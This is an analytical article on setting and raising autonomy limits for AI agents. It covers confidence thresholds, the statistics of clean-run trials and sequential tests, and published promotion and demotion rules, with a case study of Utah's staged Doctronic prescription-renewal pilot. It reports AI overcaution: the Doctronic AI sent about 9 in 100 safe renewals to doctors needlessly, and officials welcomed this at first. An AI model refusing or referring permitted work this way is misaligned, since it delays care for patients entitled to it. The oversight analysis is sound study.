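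One known difference between the July and August respondents makes the fall harder to explain. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In both months they were more willing than respondents overall to allow unreviewed changes, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers alone, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% to 61%.

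The figure had risen a month earlier. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* puts it at 66% in VentureBeat's June survey of 157 self-selected respondents. If that percentage included firms without agents, the matching figure for August is 47%, not 56%. The share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation also nearly tripled between June and July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Large organisations rarely change their policies that quickly, so some of these changes probably reflect differences in who answered. One month's fall is weak evidence that firms in general are becoming more cautious.

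Firms did have reason to be cautious, though. Among August respondents whose organisations tested agents or AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers in the past year.

Firms can also look much bolder when a survey asks a different question. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports that 59.5% of 200 senior leaders said their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production. Caylent, which sells AI and cloud services, commissioned the survey. An agent that answers customers, for instance, can also run autonomously in production without changing any live software.

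### A pipeline with a 0.83 threshold

An organisation can send only the doubtful cases to a person instead of setting one limit for every case. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a working system that does this. The system manages about 1,600 items in Jira, a program for tracking software tasks. It matches new requests to existing tickets, uses an AI model to change the code, and checks the results.

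The system gives each match a score from 0 to 1. At 0.83 or above, it may act alone, but only on kinds of task that people have approved in advance. Between 0.50 and 0.83, it sends the item to a person, and below 0.50, it stops and sends the item back through intake. Calboreanu describes this as a conservative default.

The score is s = 0.6 × SM + 0.4 × J. SM measures how much of the two texts matches, character by character and in the same order. J is the number of distinct words the texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Calboreanu refers to an "AI-generated" confidence score at one point, but this formula only measures how closely a request resembles a ticket, not how likely the AI is to fix the problem correctly.

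Two tickets can have nearly the same wording but mean different things. "Block refunds over $100 for late parcels" and "Block refunds over $500 for late parcels" differ in one character out of 40, so their character similarity (SM) is 0.975. They share six of their eight distinct words, so their word overlap (J) is 0.75. Their combined score is 0.885, high enough for the pipeline to treat them as the same request without a person checking.

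The pipeline doesn't rely on this score alone. The AI works in an isolated copy of the code, a standard run has a 45-minute budget, and a person must review any change over 200 lines. In the first evaluation, all 152 runs finished without getting stuck in an unrecoverable state, but this measures stability, not whether the fixes were correct. Calboreanu counts six of ten security tickets as completed autonomously, although people edited the code for two of those six. The 0.83 threshold began as a default setting, which operators refined by reviewing matches.

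The AI model's stated confidence would be a better basis for the rule only if the model were *calibrated*, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Even then, 0.83 would be much too low for the refund shop. A calibrated agent with 83% confidence is wrong in 17% of cases, so it would lose an average of $34 in wrong refunds to save $4. Under the shop's 1.5% threshold for checking, a clerk should see every case in which the agent's confidence is below 98.5%.

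There is also little evidence about whether agents are calibrated. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, standard benchmarks don't assess whether agents can recognise when they are likely to fail. In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) examined twelve benchmark studies of agents that work with maps and satellite images and found that none measured calibration.

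Three of the benchmarks included tasks with no valid answer, and the more capable models were not reliably better at rejecting them. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. Each comparison covered 8 to 11 models, too few to rule out a link between capability and rejecting unsolvable tasks. Newer models may also do better.

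Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use confidence scores more safely. A second model scores each output, and experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample shows the team how often high-scoring outputs are wrong. The refund shop could learn the same thing by recording the agent's confidence while clerks still approve every case. It would then choose a threshold only after comparing confidence with actual errors.

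### Three staged paths

Several researchers have arranged these limits into a sequence. Zhao and colleagues propose one for IT operations, and Angelidis and colleagues propose one for mapping disasters from satellite images. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, offer a 90-day plan for small and medium-sized companies.

| Stage | IT operations | Crisis mapping | Smaller firms |
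|---|---|---|---|
| Before live cases | Replay of past incidents | Benchmarks that include unanswerable tasks, then replay of past emergencies | Choice of process, owners and data (days 1–45) |
| Shadow mode | Read-only investigation of live alerts | Work on live emergencies, with nothing released | Prototype runs beside staff (days 46–70) |
| Human approval | Actions with a preview and a way to undo them | Maps go through normal quality control | Staff approve standard cases (days 71–85) |
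| Next step | Small live release, then autonomy within set bounds | Autonomy on low-consequence tasks only | Decision on whether to expand (days 86–90) |
| Response to trouble | Return to shadow mode | Demotion after failure or a change in performance | Kill switch, which staff test during the approval stage |

All three paths are proposals, whereas Utah has used a staged path for an AI that renews prescriptions. Of the three, the path for IT operations has the most practical support, because organisations have already used some of its stages separately. Zhao and colleagues cite read-only systems that have investigated live alerts, and nine production experiments with Narya, an older system that chooses from a small set of fixes. But those experiments did not test a language-model agent moving through all the stages.

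The crisis-mapping path is supported by less evidence. Angelidis and colleagues found that no agent had formally passed even the first stage, because no benchmark reported both repeated success on the same task and the ability to decline unanswerable tasks. They let the emergency services that would use the agent set the pass marks.

Koch and Wellbrock say their plan is conceptual and needs validation through case studies, expert interviews or similar work. They also warn that reviewers who lack time, clear criteria or the authority to reject an output carry responsibility without real control.

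A plan measured in days may also produce too few cases. The approval stage lasts 15 days, so a shop with 10 refunds a day would process 150. If the agent made no errors, the upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 2%, which is the break-even rate for $200 errors. A single error would raise the bound to about 3%, and the shop would need a longer trial. With refunds capped at $50, the break-even rate is 8%, and either result would be low enough.

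## How much evidence justifies raising the limit?

The upper confidence bound of 2% for 150 refunds without an error comes from a short calculation. If the agent errs in a share e of cases, and the cases are independent, it gets N cases in a row right with probability (1 − e)^N. The bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)^N = 0.05

The shop rules out any higher error rate because it would make the clean record even less likely. To rule out an error rate of e, the shop needs N = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − e) clean cases, rounded up. For small error rates, N is close to 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three.

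| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still possible | Refund agent's average result per case at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | −$48 |
| 59 | 5% | −$6 |
| 149 | 2% | $0 |
| 299 | 1% | +$2 |
| 598 | 0.5% | +$3 |

The shop needs 149 clean cases to rule out an error rate above its 2% break-even rate, and 199 to meet the stricter 1.5% threshold for dropping the clerks' checks. A $50 cap on refunds raises the break-even rate to 8%, so 36 clean cases are enough.

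*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the same formula to criticise a common rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten cases are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

Reading the upper bound on the error rate as the chance that the next action fails overstates the risk. Someone who starts out thinking that every error rate is equally likely should put that chance at 1/(N + 2) after N clean cases, which is about 8% after ten. A shop that is indifferent to risk should use this figure, which falls below 2% after 49 clean cases. A more cautious shop would wait for the upper bound to fall below 2%, which takes another 100 clean cases.

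The rule also makes it hard for good agents to pass. An agent that errs in 1% of cases has only a 22% chance of completing 149 cases without an error. In a longer trial, the shop can allow some errors and still rule out a 2% error rate, for example after one error in 236 cases or two in 313. If it plans a trial of 1,000 cases and accepts up to 12 errors, an agent with a 1% error rate passes 79% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate passes less than 5% of the time.

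### Records that look better than they are

The formula is valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose the shop's 150 refunds came in 15 batches of ten almost identical claims, and the agent gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong. The shop then has only 15 independent cases, and the upper bound is 18% instead of 2%. Taneja and Weber make the same point about an agent's repeated actions on one resource and treat the number in the formula as a minimum.

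A pilot can also contain too many easy cases. Suppose the agent errs in 0.5% of easy refunds and 6% of hard ones. If nine in ten pilot cases are easy, its error rate in the pilot is about 1%. If half the cases in ordinary traffic are hard, the rate rises to 3.25% and the shop loses money. An approval record can also make the agent look more reliable than it is, because the good results are partly due to clerks who stop the bad refunds.

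Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a track record describes one configuration, and that a new model, new prompts or new surrounding software reopens the question of whether the agent is reliable. If last year's model handled five thousand refunds without an error, that does not give the shop a bound on the error rate of this year's model.

The shop could instead compare the two versions on the same cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a rule for this. The shop would subtract one margin for sampling error and another for possible scoring bias from the average improvement in the test, and accept the update only if the remainder exceeds a minimum worthwhile gain. Suppose a new model handles 3 percentage points more refunds correctly, the margins are 2 points and 0.5 points, and the minimum gain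 is 1 point. Only 0.5 points remain, so the shop keeps the old model or runs a bigger test. The rule also requires evidence that the update has not made other measures, such as privacy or speed, worse by more than a set amount.

### Checking until the result looks good

A manager who wants to promote the agent may check the results every week and stop the trial as soon as the upper bound on its error rate drops to 2%. For example, the shop might promote the agent if it makes no errors in 149 cases, at most one in 236, or at most two in 313. An agent that errs in exactly 2% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three. If the manager keeps adding cases and checking the bound, such an agent is certain to pass eventually.

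A rule that demands an unbroken run has the same weakness if the count restarts after each error. Taneja and Weber calculate that a system with a 2% error rate would need an average of about 965 approvals to reach 149 clean ones in a row, and they present this as the human labour that promotion requires. It also means that a system exactly at the tolerated error rate will eventually be promoted. Even a system that errs in 4% of cases would be promoted after about 11,000 approvals on average.

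Sequential testing limits the chance of a wrong promotion over the whole trial, however often anyone checks the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to tests of dangerous capabilities. It defines an evaluation method as valid only if the method's probability of ever wrongly certifying a system stays below the chosen level, even when the evaluator decides along the way which tests to run and when to stop. The paper also warns that the usual guarantee no longer applies if the evaluator chooses the acceptance rule after seeing results.

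The statistician Abraham Wald published a general test of this kind in 1945, and the shop can use a simple version. The score starts at 1. Each correct refund multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, and each wrong one halves it. Each multiplier is the probability of that result from an agent that errs in 1% of cases, divided by its probability from an agent that errs in 2%. The shop promotes the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

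If the agent's true error rate is 2% or more, the score does not tend to rise, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The manager can therefore check it after every refund. But the trial takes longer, since an agent with no errors needs 296 cases instead of 149, and each error adds about 69 more. An agent that errs in 1% of cases would pass after roughly 960 cases on average.

### Testing a hundred task types

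The same problem arises when an organisation tests many kinds of task at once. Suppose the shop divides its work into 100 types, the agent errs in exactly 2% of cases of each type, and the shop promotes any type that passes a test at the 5% level. It should expect to promote about five types wrongly. The chance of at least one wrong promotion is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Taneja and Weber give these figures for their system, which keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and type of action. They assume that every type is right at the limit, so the figures are close to a worst case. A type with a 4% error rate would have no errors in 149 cases only about 0.2% of the time.

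The shop can keep the total risk at 5% by testing each type at the 0.05% level. Each type then needs 377 clean cases, or 37,700 altogether instead of 14,900. The extra testing is probably not worth it for ordinary refunds, because wrongly promoting a type with a 2% error rate costs the shop only $1 a case more than keeping prior approval. The stricter test makes more sense when one wrong promotion could do serious damage.

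### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure rule is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a case, the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

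No developer had come close to the 275 million miles needed to show that automated cars were as safe as human drivers. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million autonomous miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement over human drivers at 5 billion miles. The paper criticises the statistical approximation behind the 5 billion figure as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but the 275 million figure comes from the exact formula.

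Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has about that many miles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, they would have passed 275 million in July.

Waymo has not passed RAND's test because its record includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car. RAND's human death rate includes crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité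 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths because injuries are far more common. El Español reports that Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

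These results still depend on where the cars drove. Clubic reports that in the Institute's study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers' rate. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars covered only pre-mapped urban roads. Data from such roads is weak evidence of how the cars would perform on rural highways at night, no matter how many miles it covers.

### Errors too rare to test for

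Most organisations will never have anything like Waymo's data. The refund shop would lose $200,000 if its payment processor closed its account. To justify a saving of $4 a case, the shop would have to show that a closure happens less than once in 50,000 refunds, which takes about 150,000 clean cases. At 10,000 refunds a year, the trial would last 15 years, and the shop would replace the agent's model many times before it ended.

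Jarmak concludes that when a failure is rare and severe enough, a local record cannot justify giving an action more autonomy, even if every result so far has been good. Taneja and Weber apply this in their system, which sorts agents' actions into 33 classes. Thirteen of them always need a person, including deleting repositories, changing access rights and releasing software. An organisation that wants to automate such an action needs another reason to think it is safe. For example, it could pool its results with those of other users, or make the harm smaller or reversible.

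A low error rate per action can also add up to a high risk over time. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 unsupervised actions with an error rate of 0.5% have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. The shop can accept that if each failure is one wrong refund. If a single failure could close its account, the shop should set a limit on the risk for the whole year and use it to calculate the acceptable error rate per refund.

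The risk from repeated attempts also depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers run an agent ten times at each stage, and it fails every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results show this for only 10 attempts. Both conclusions assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which testers cannot confirm from the test results.

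### Published rules for promotion and demotion

Several proposals turn such evidence into a standing rule. *The Digital Apprentice* counts how often people correct an agent's work over fixed windows of consecutive outputs. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, counts work cycles instead. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* focuses on when evidence is no longer valid. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system Microsoft uses to repair faults in its cloud network.

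| Source | Evidence for promotion | Response to trouble |
|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Correction rate below a cutoff and lower than three windows earlier, plus a person's authorisation | Automatic demotion when the correction rate passes another cutoff |
| Bara | 3, 5 or 8 cycles, depending on the level, with few errors and none of them critical | Demotion at once after a critical error, or after two cycles with too many errors |
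| Taneja and Weber | A run of clean approvals, such as 29, 59 or 149, set by the tolerated error rate | The count restarts after a rejection |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | Evidence that is still valid and fits current conditions | Less authority when the evidence no longer applies |
| Malik | Sustained results above thresholds on five measures, including success rate and human overrides | Automatic demotion for the affected type of incident |

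Bara's cycle counts are hard to judge without knowing how many outputs someone checks in each cycle. In his example, one of a software team's two-week cycles includes three pieces of interface code. If someone checked three outputs every cycle, the promotions after 3, 5 and 8 cycles would rest on 9, 15 and 24 outputs. Even if all were correct, the upper bounds on the error rate would be 28%, 18% and 12%. If a shop checked 50 refunds a cycle and found no errors, the bounds after the same numbers of cycles would be 2.0%, 1.2% and 0.7%.

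The last promotion may rest on even less evidence, because by then the agent already works alone and people check only a sample of its output. In Bara's example, the team checks two of the agent's five automated software tests, finds both correct, and later discovers a fault in one of the other three. Eight cycles with two checks each would give 16 checked outputs and, if all were correct, an upper bound of 17% on the error rate. Bara describes the thresholds as "reasoned estimates" that need calibration. The simplest improvement would be to require a minimum number of checked cases as well as cycles.

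Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense for the refund shop because mistakenly returning a good agent to prior approval costs $1 a case, while letting an agent with a 4% error rate work alone costs $5 a case. The shop should therefore require less evidence to demote an agent than to promote one.

The rule in *The Digital Apprentice* requires the correction rate to be strictly lower than it was three windows earlier. An agent with no corrections in either window fails this condition because it has not improved, while an agent with a constant 2% correction rate and windows of 50 outputs would meet it by luck about a third of the time. The rule also has a cutoff on the correction rate itself, which is therefore the more useful test, but the paper gives no value for the cutoff or the window size.

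Malik does not publish thresholds either, though his system is the only one in the table that handles production work at this scale. He reports that it resolves over 90% of well-understood types of incident without human involvement, and that fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary. If failures rise across all types of incident, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* covers cases where the agent stays the same but the world changes. If a trading agent earned its authority in calm markets, the old results no longer apply when prices start to swing violently, and the agent may need a person's approval or smaller trading limits until conditions return to normal or new evidence arrives. The paper's system also rechecks actions already waiting. It gives each change in the agent's authority a new version number, so an order approved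 under version 41 fails at the last step if the agent's limit has since dropped under version 42. So far, its author has tested the system only in simulated trading.

A similar rule at the refund shop might suspend the agent's autonomy at the start of the Christmas season, when gifts and first-time customers change the mix of claims. The shop would then need to collect enough holiday cases to restore that autonomy, and a tight limit could slow this down.

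### The 95% approval rule

In a 2026 article, the practitioner Priya C suggests giving an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. Jarmak criticises this rule, and the article reports no measurement to support the 95% figure.

The rule would be far too loose for the refund shop. If the other 5% of proposals are wrong refunds, an agent working alone would lose the shop $6 a case. The rule could also be too strict for a job such as drafting emails, where people might change 20% of the drafts just to adjust the tone. Jarmak recommends recording what the reviewer changed, because correcting punctuation and correcting the target of a database change mean very different things. A team that counts only approvals can miss these corrections, since the approval rate is 100% even if a reviewer fixes every proposal before approving it.

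A percentage also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. An agent with 19 clean approvals out of 20 meets the 95% rule, but its true error rate could be as high as 22%. Jarmak compares nine clean approvals out of ten with 90 out of 100. Both approval rates are 90%, but the upper bound on the error rate is 39% for the first and 16% for the second.

Jarmak suggests that a team first decide how large a rise in failures would make greater autonomy unacceptable, and then work out how many cases it needs to detect a rise of that size. The team should also count rejected and abandoned proposals, since leaving them out makes the agent look better than it is. Before the agent handles its first case, the refund shop would therefore write down the 2% limit, the size of the trial and the number of errors it will accept.

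## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions in stages?

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals began with a written plan for reducing doctors' checks in stages. The plan set the number of patients for each stage, but not how well the AI had to perform before the next stage could begin. A year after the state signed the plan, doctors were still approving every renewal.

The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs an online health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah normally lets only licensed clinicians authorise a renewal. But its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. All three parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on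 23 and 24 October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action against Doctronic over renewals that followed the plan, but patients kept their right to sue.

The service opened in December and charged $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

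### Evidence from urgent care

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which researchers compared the AI with the clinicians who had treated the patients by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis agreed in 81%. Doctronic's two co-founders co-wrote the study.

Four mismatched plans in 500 cases give an upper confidence bound of 1.8% on the rate of mismatches. This figure is fairly precise, but it comes from urgent care rather than prescription renewal, a difference GRADE reviewers would call indirectness. In urgent care, the clinician has to diagnose and treat a new complaint. A renewal patient already has a diagnosis and a drug, so the clinician has to find out whether anything has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or the other drugs they take.

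The 99.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI's and the clinician's top diagnoses differed in 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four, so in at least 91 cases the plans matched despite different diagnoses. Perhaps those illnesses needed similar treatment, or perhaps the researchers counted loosely similar plans as a match. A matching plan therefore doesn't show that the AI's diagnosis was right. The study was a reasonable basis for trying the AI with a doctor approving each renewal, as Utah did at first, but a poor basis for letting it work alone.

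### What the AI could renew

The AI could renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician had already prescribed the drug and it was on a list of 192. The list ranges from ibuprofen and vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI could not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may misuse it). After a limited number of renewals, patients had to see a clinician.

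To use the service, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the photograph with the patient's records in Surescripts, a prescription database. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it prepares the prescription for the patient's pharmacy.

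Some cases go automatically to a Utah-licensed doctor, for example when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when the case is too complex, when the information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI generated the renewal, and they can also refer it to a doctor.

### Three phases and an amendment

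Within this scope, the signed agreement raises the AI's autonomy ceiling in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Accounts differ on the size of the first phase. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a legal commentary, puts it at 250 patients. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review both reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the discrepancy. The agreement originally moved the AI to phase two after 250 prescriptions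 in total, but the parties changed it so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The Office must also approve each move. The FAQ gives no date for the change to the agreement.

Fortune reported that doctors would check 10% of cases after the first 250, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the same figure for phase two. Both reports appear to describe phase three instead. The agreement requires doctors to review every phase-two renewal, state officials repeated in April 2026 that random sampling would start only in phase three, and the Office's list of amendments includes no change to this requirement.

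The amendment made phase one much more informative. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would get fewer than two. The drug list has nine classes. If these are the groups that now advance separately, doctors will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

But each class still mixes safe and risky drugs. The blood thinner class includes aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. If most of the 250 renewals in that class were for aspirin, the AI could start renewing apixaban without prior approval after doctors had checked only a handful of apixaban cases.

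### What 250 cases could show

If doctors found no wrong renewals among 250, the zero-failure rule would put the upper confidence bound on the AI's error rate at 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. A needless month of vitamin E would do little harm, but a month of blood thinners could kill a patient who had started bleeding internally. If doctors found no wrong renewals among the 1,000 patients in phase two, the bound would fall to 0.3%, assuming one renewal each.

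Phase three would provide much less evidence per month. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors reviewed 5% of them, the doctors would see 50. An AI with a 1% error rate would make about ten wrong renewals, and the doctors would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

The agreement names three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. It sets no pass mark for any of them, so the Office has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. This makes it easier for an impatient official to move the AI to the next phase too soon, or for a nervous one to hold it back indefinitely.

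### Results after five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97% of cases.

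The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Reviewers thought 69% of these referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious. By their judgment, out of every 100 requests, the AI made about 19 appropriate referrals and about 9 overly cautious ones.

| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, the second agreed with the AI | 4 |
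| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor supported renewal on the information available | 2 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | The referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | The referral was overly cautious | 9 |

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, the margin of error on the 91% would be about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 1,000 renewals. Without the number, nobody outside the program can calculate an upper confidence bound.

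First reviewers did not accept 9% of the AI's recommendations, typically because they wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, before renewing. Some of those patients may have been safe to continue, so the 9% is not an error rate. The 97% figure overstates agreement, because second doctors looked only at cases the first had queried and so could only raise the AI's score. If they had also read the renewals the first doctors accepted and queried one in twenty, both doctors would have agreed with the AI only 86% of the time.

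Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, so outsiders have reason to want them repeated. The state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between doctors is a sensible baseline, because 91% agreement with the AI is less worrying if two doctors also agree on only 91% of renewals. However, the slides give no figure for agreement between doctors, and two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

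About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its AI and a doctor disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Since doctors had approved every prescription, this record can't show how many patients would have been harmed if the AI had worked alone.

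State officials wrote in the data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" for a new system and that they were in no hurry to reduce the unnecessary referrals. This makes sense while a doctor has to see every case anyway, because an unnecessary referral then takes the doctor little extra time. In later phases, each one would delay the drug for a patient who could safely have had it at once.

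Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. A looser setting might also approve some of the 19 requests in every 100 that the AI correctly referred. Doctors would need to test that setting on new cases.

### Judging without the full medical record

Doctors who agreed with the AI were agreeing that renewal was appropriate based on the information it had collected. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but a medical record may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital notes. Suppose a patient taking metformin, a diabetes drug, has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. The AI may recommend renewal and the doctor may agree, in which case the renewal will count in the AI's favour.

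In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to medical records. It noted that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Busy clinics often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can use the pharmacy's own files to give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed. A strict requirement would also exclude many people who have no regular doctor, a group that one estimate puts at 22.1% of adults in Utah.

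This is the right comparison, though the memo includes the caveat that it is limited. A pharmacist usually meets the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the AI has only a conversation. The pilot is also for patients with long-term illnesses, for whom a history over time is most useful.

The Office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined both. One reason the memo gives for this is that the drug list already excludes medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also proposes laboratory tests for patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, which are all on the list, so the list was less cautious than described.

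For the three blood thinners, the memo proposes questions about bleeding before each renewal, a first supply of only 30 days, and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The Office later confirmed that it had removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, which leaves 190 drugs. The state's slides also mention better requirements for medical records, but the Office's published summary of contract changes covers only the two drugs and the new phase-one rule.

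### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, before the state published any results, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

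The American College of Physicians also objected, arguing that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that an illness is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) rejected the idea that a state can treat renewals as low-risk paperwork.

State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They declined to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The Office and the board later set up a joint working group.

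The reply is persuasive about phase one. As long as doctors caught the AI's mistakes, suspending the pilot would have protected few patients and stopped the evidence from coming in. But the board also worried about an AI renewing prescriptions with no doctor involved. The officials could only promise that the AI would have to prove consistently safe first, and without pass marks the board couldn't know what that meant.

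The two sides could at least have agreed on who would pay for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet settled whether a company is liable for its AI's errors as a doctor would be. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office's May memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, which would give Doctronic a stronger reason to keep its own limits tight because it could have to pay more for wrong renewals.

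### Benefits that nobody has measured

The case for the pilot is that people go without medicine because renewals are slow or expensive. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States happen because patients don't take their medication, and that about 30% of the problem is that prescriptions are hard to get. Even if both numbers are right, they do not measure how many people take their medicine more reliably because of Doctronic.

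Three months in, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about the convenience of a service that works at any hour and in several languages. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect basic safety data first and to measure health and economic effects in later phases. Doctors still check each renewal, so the pilot cannot yet show how much work the AI would save them if they stopped.

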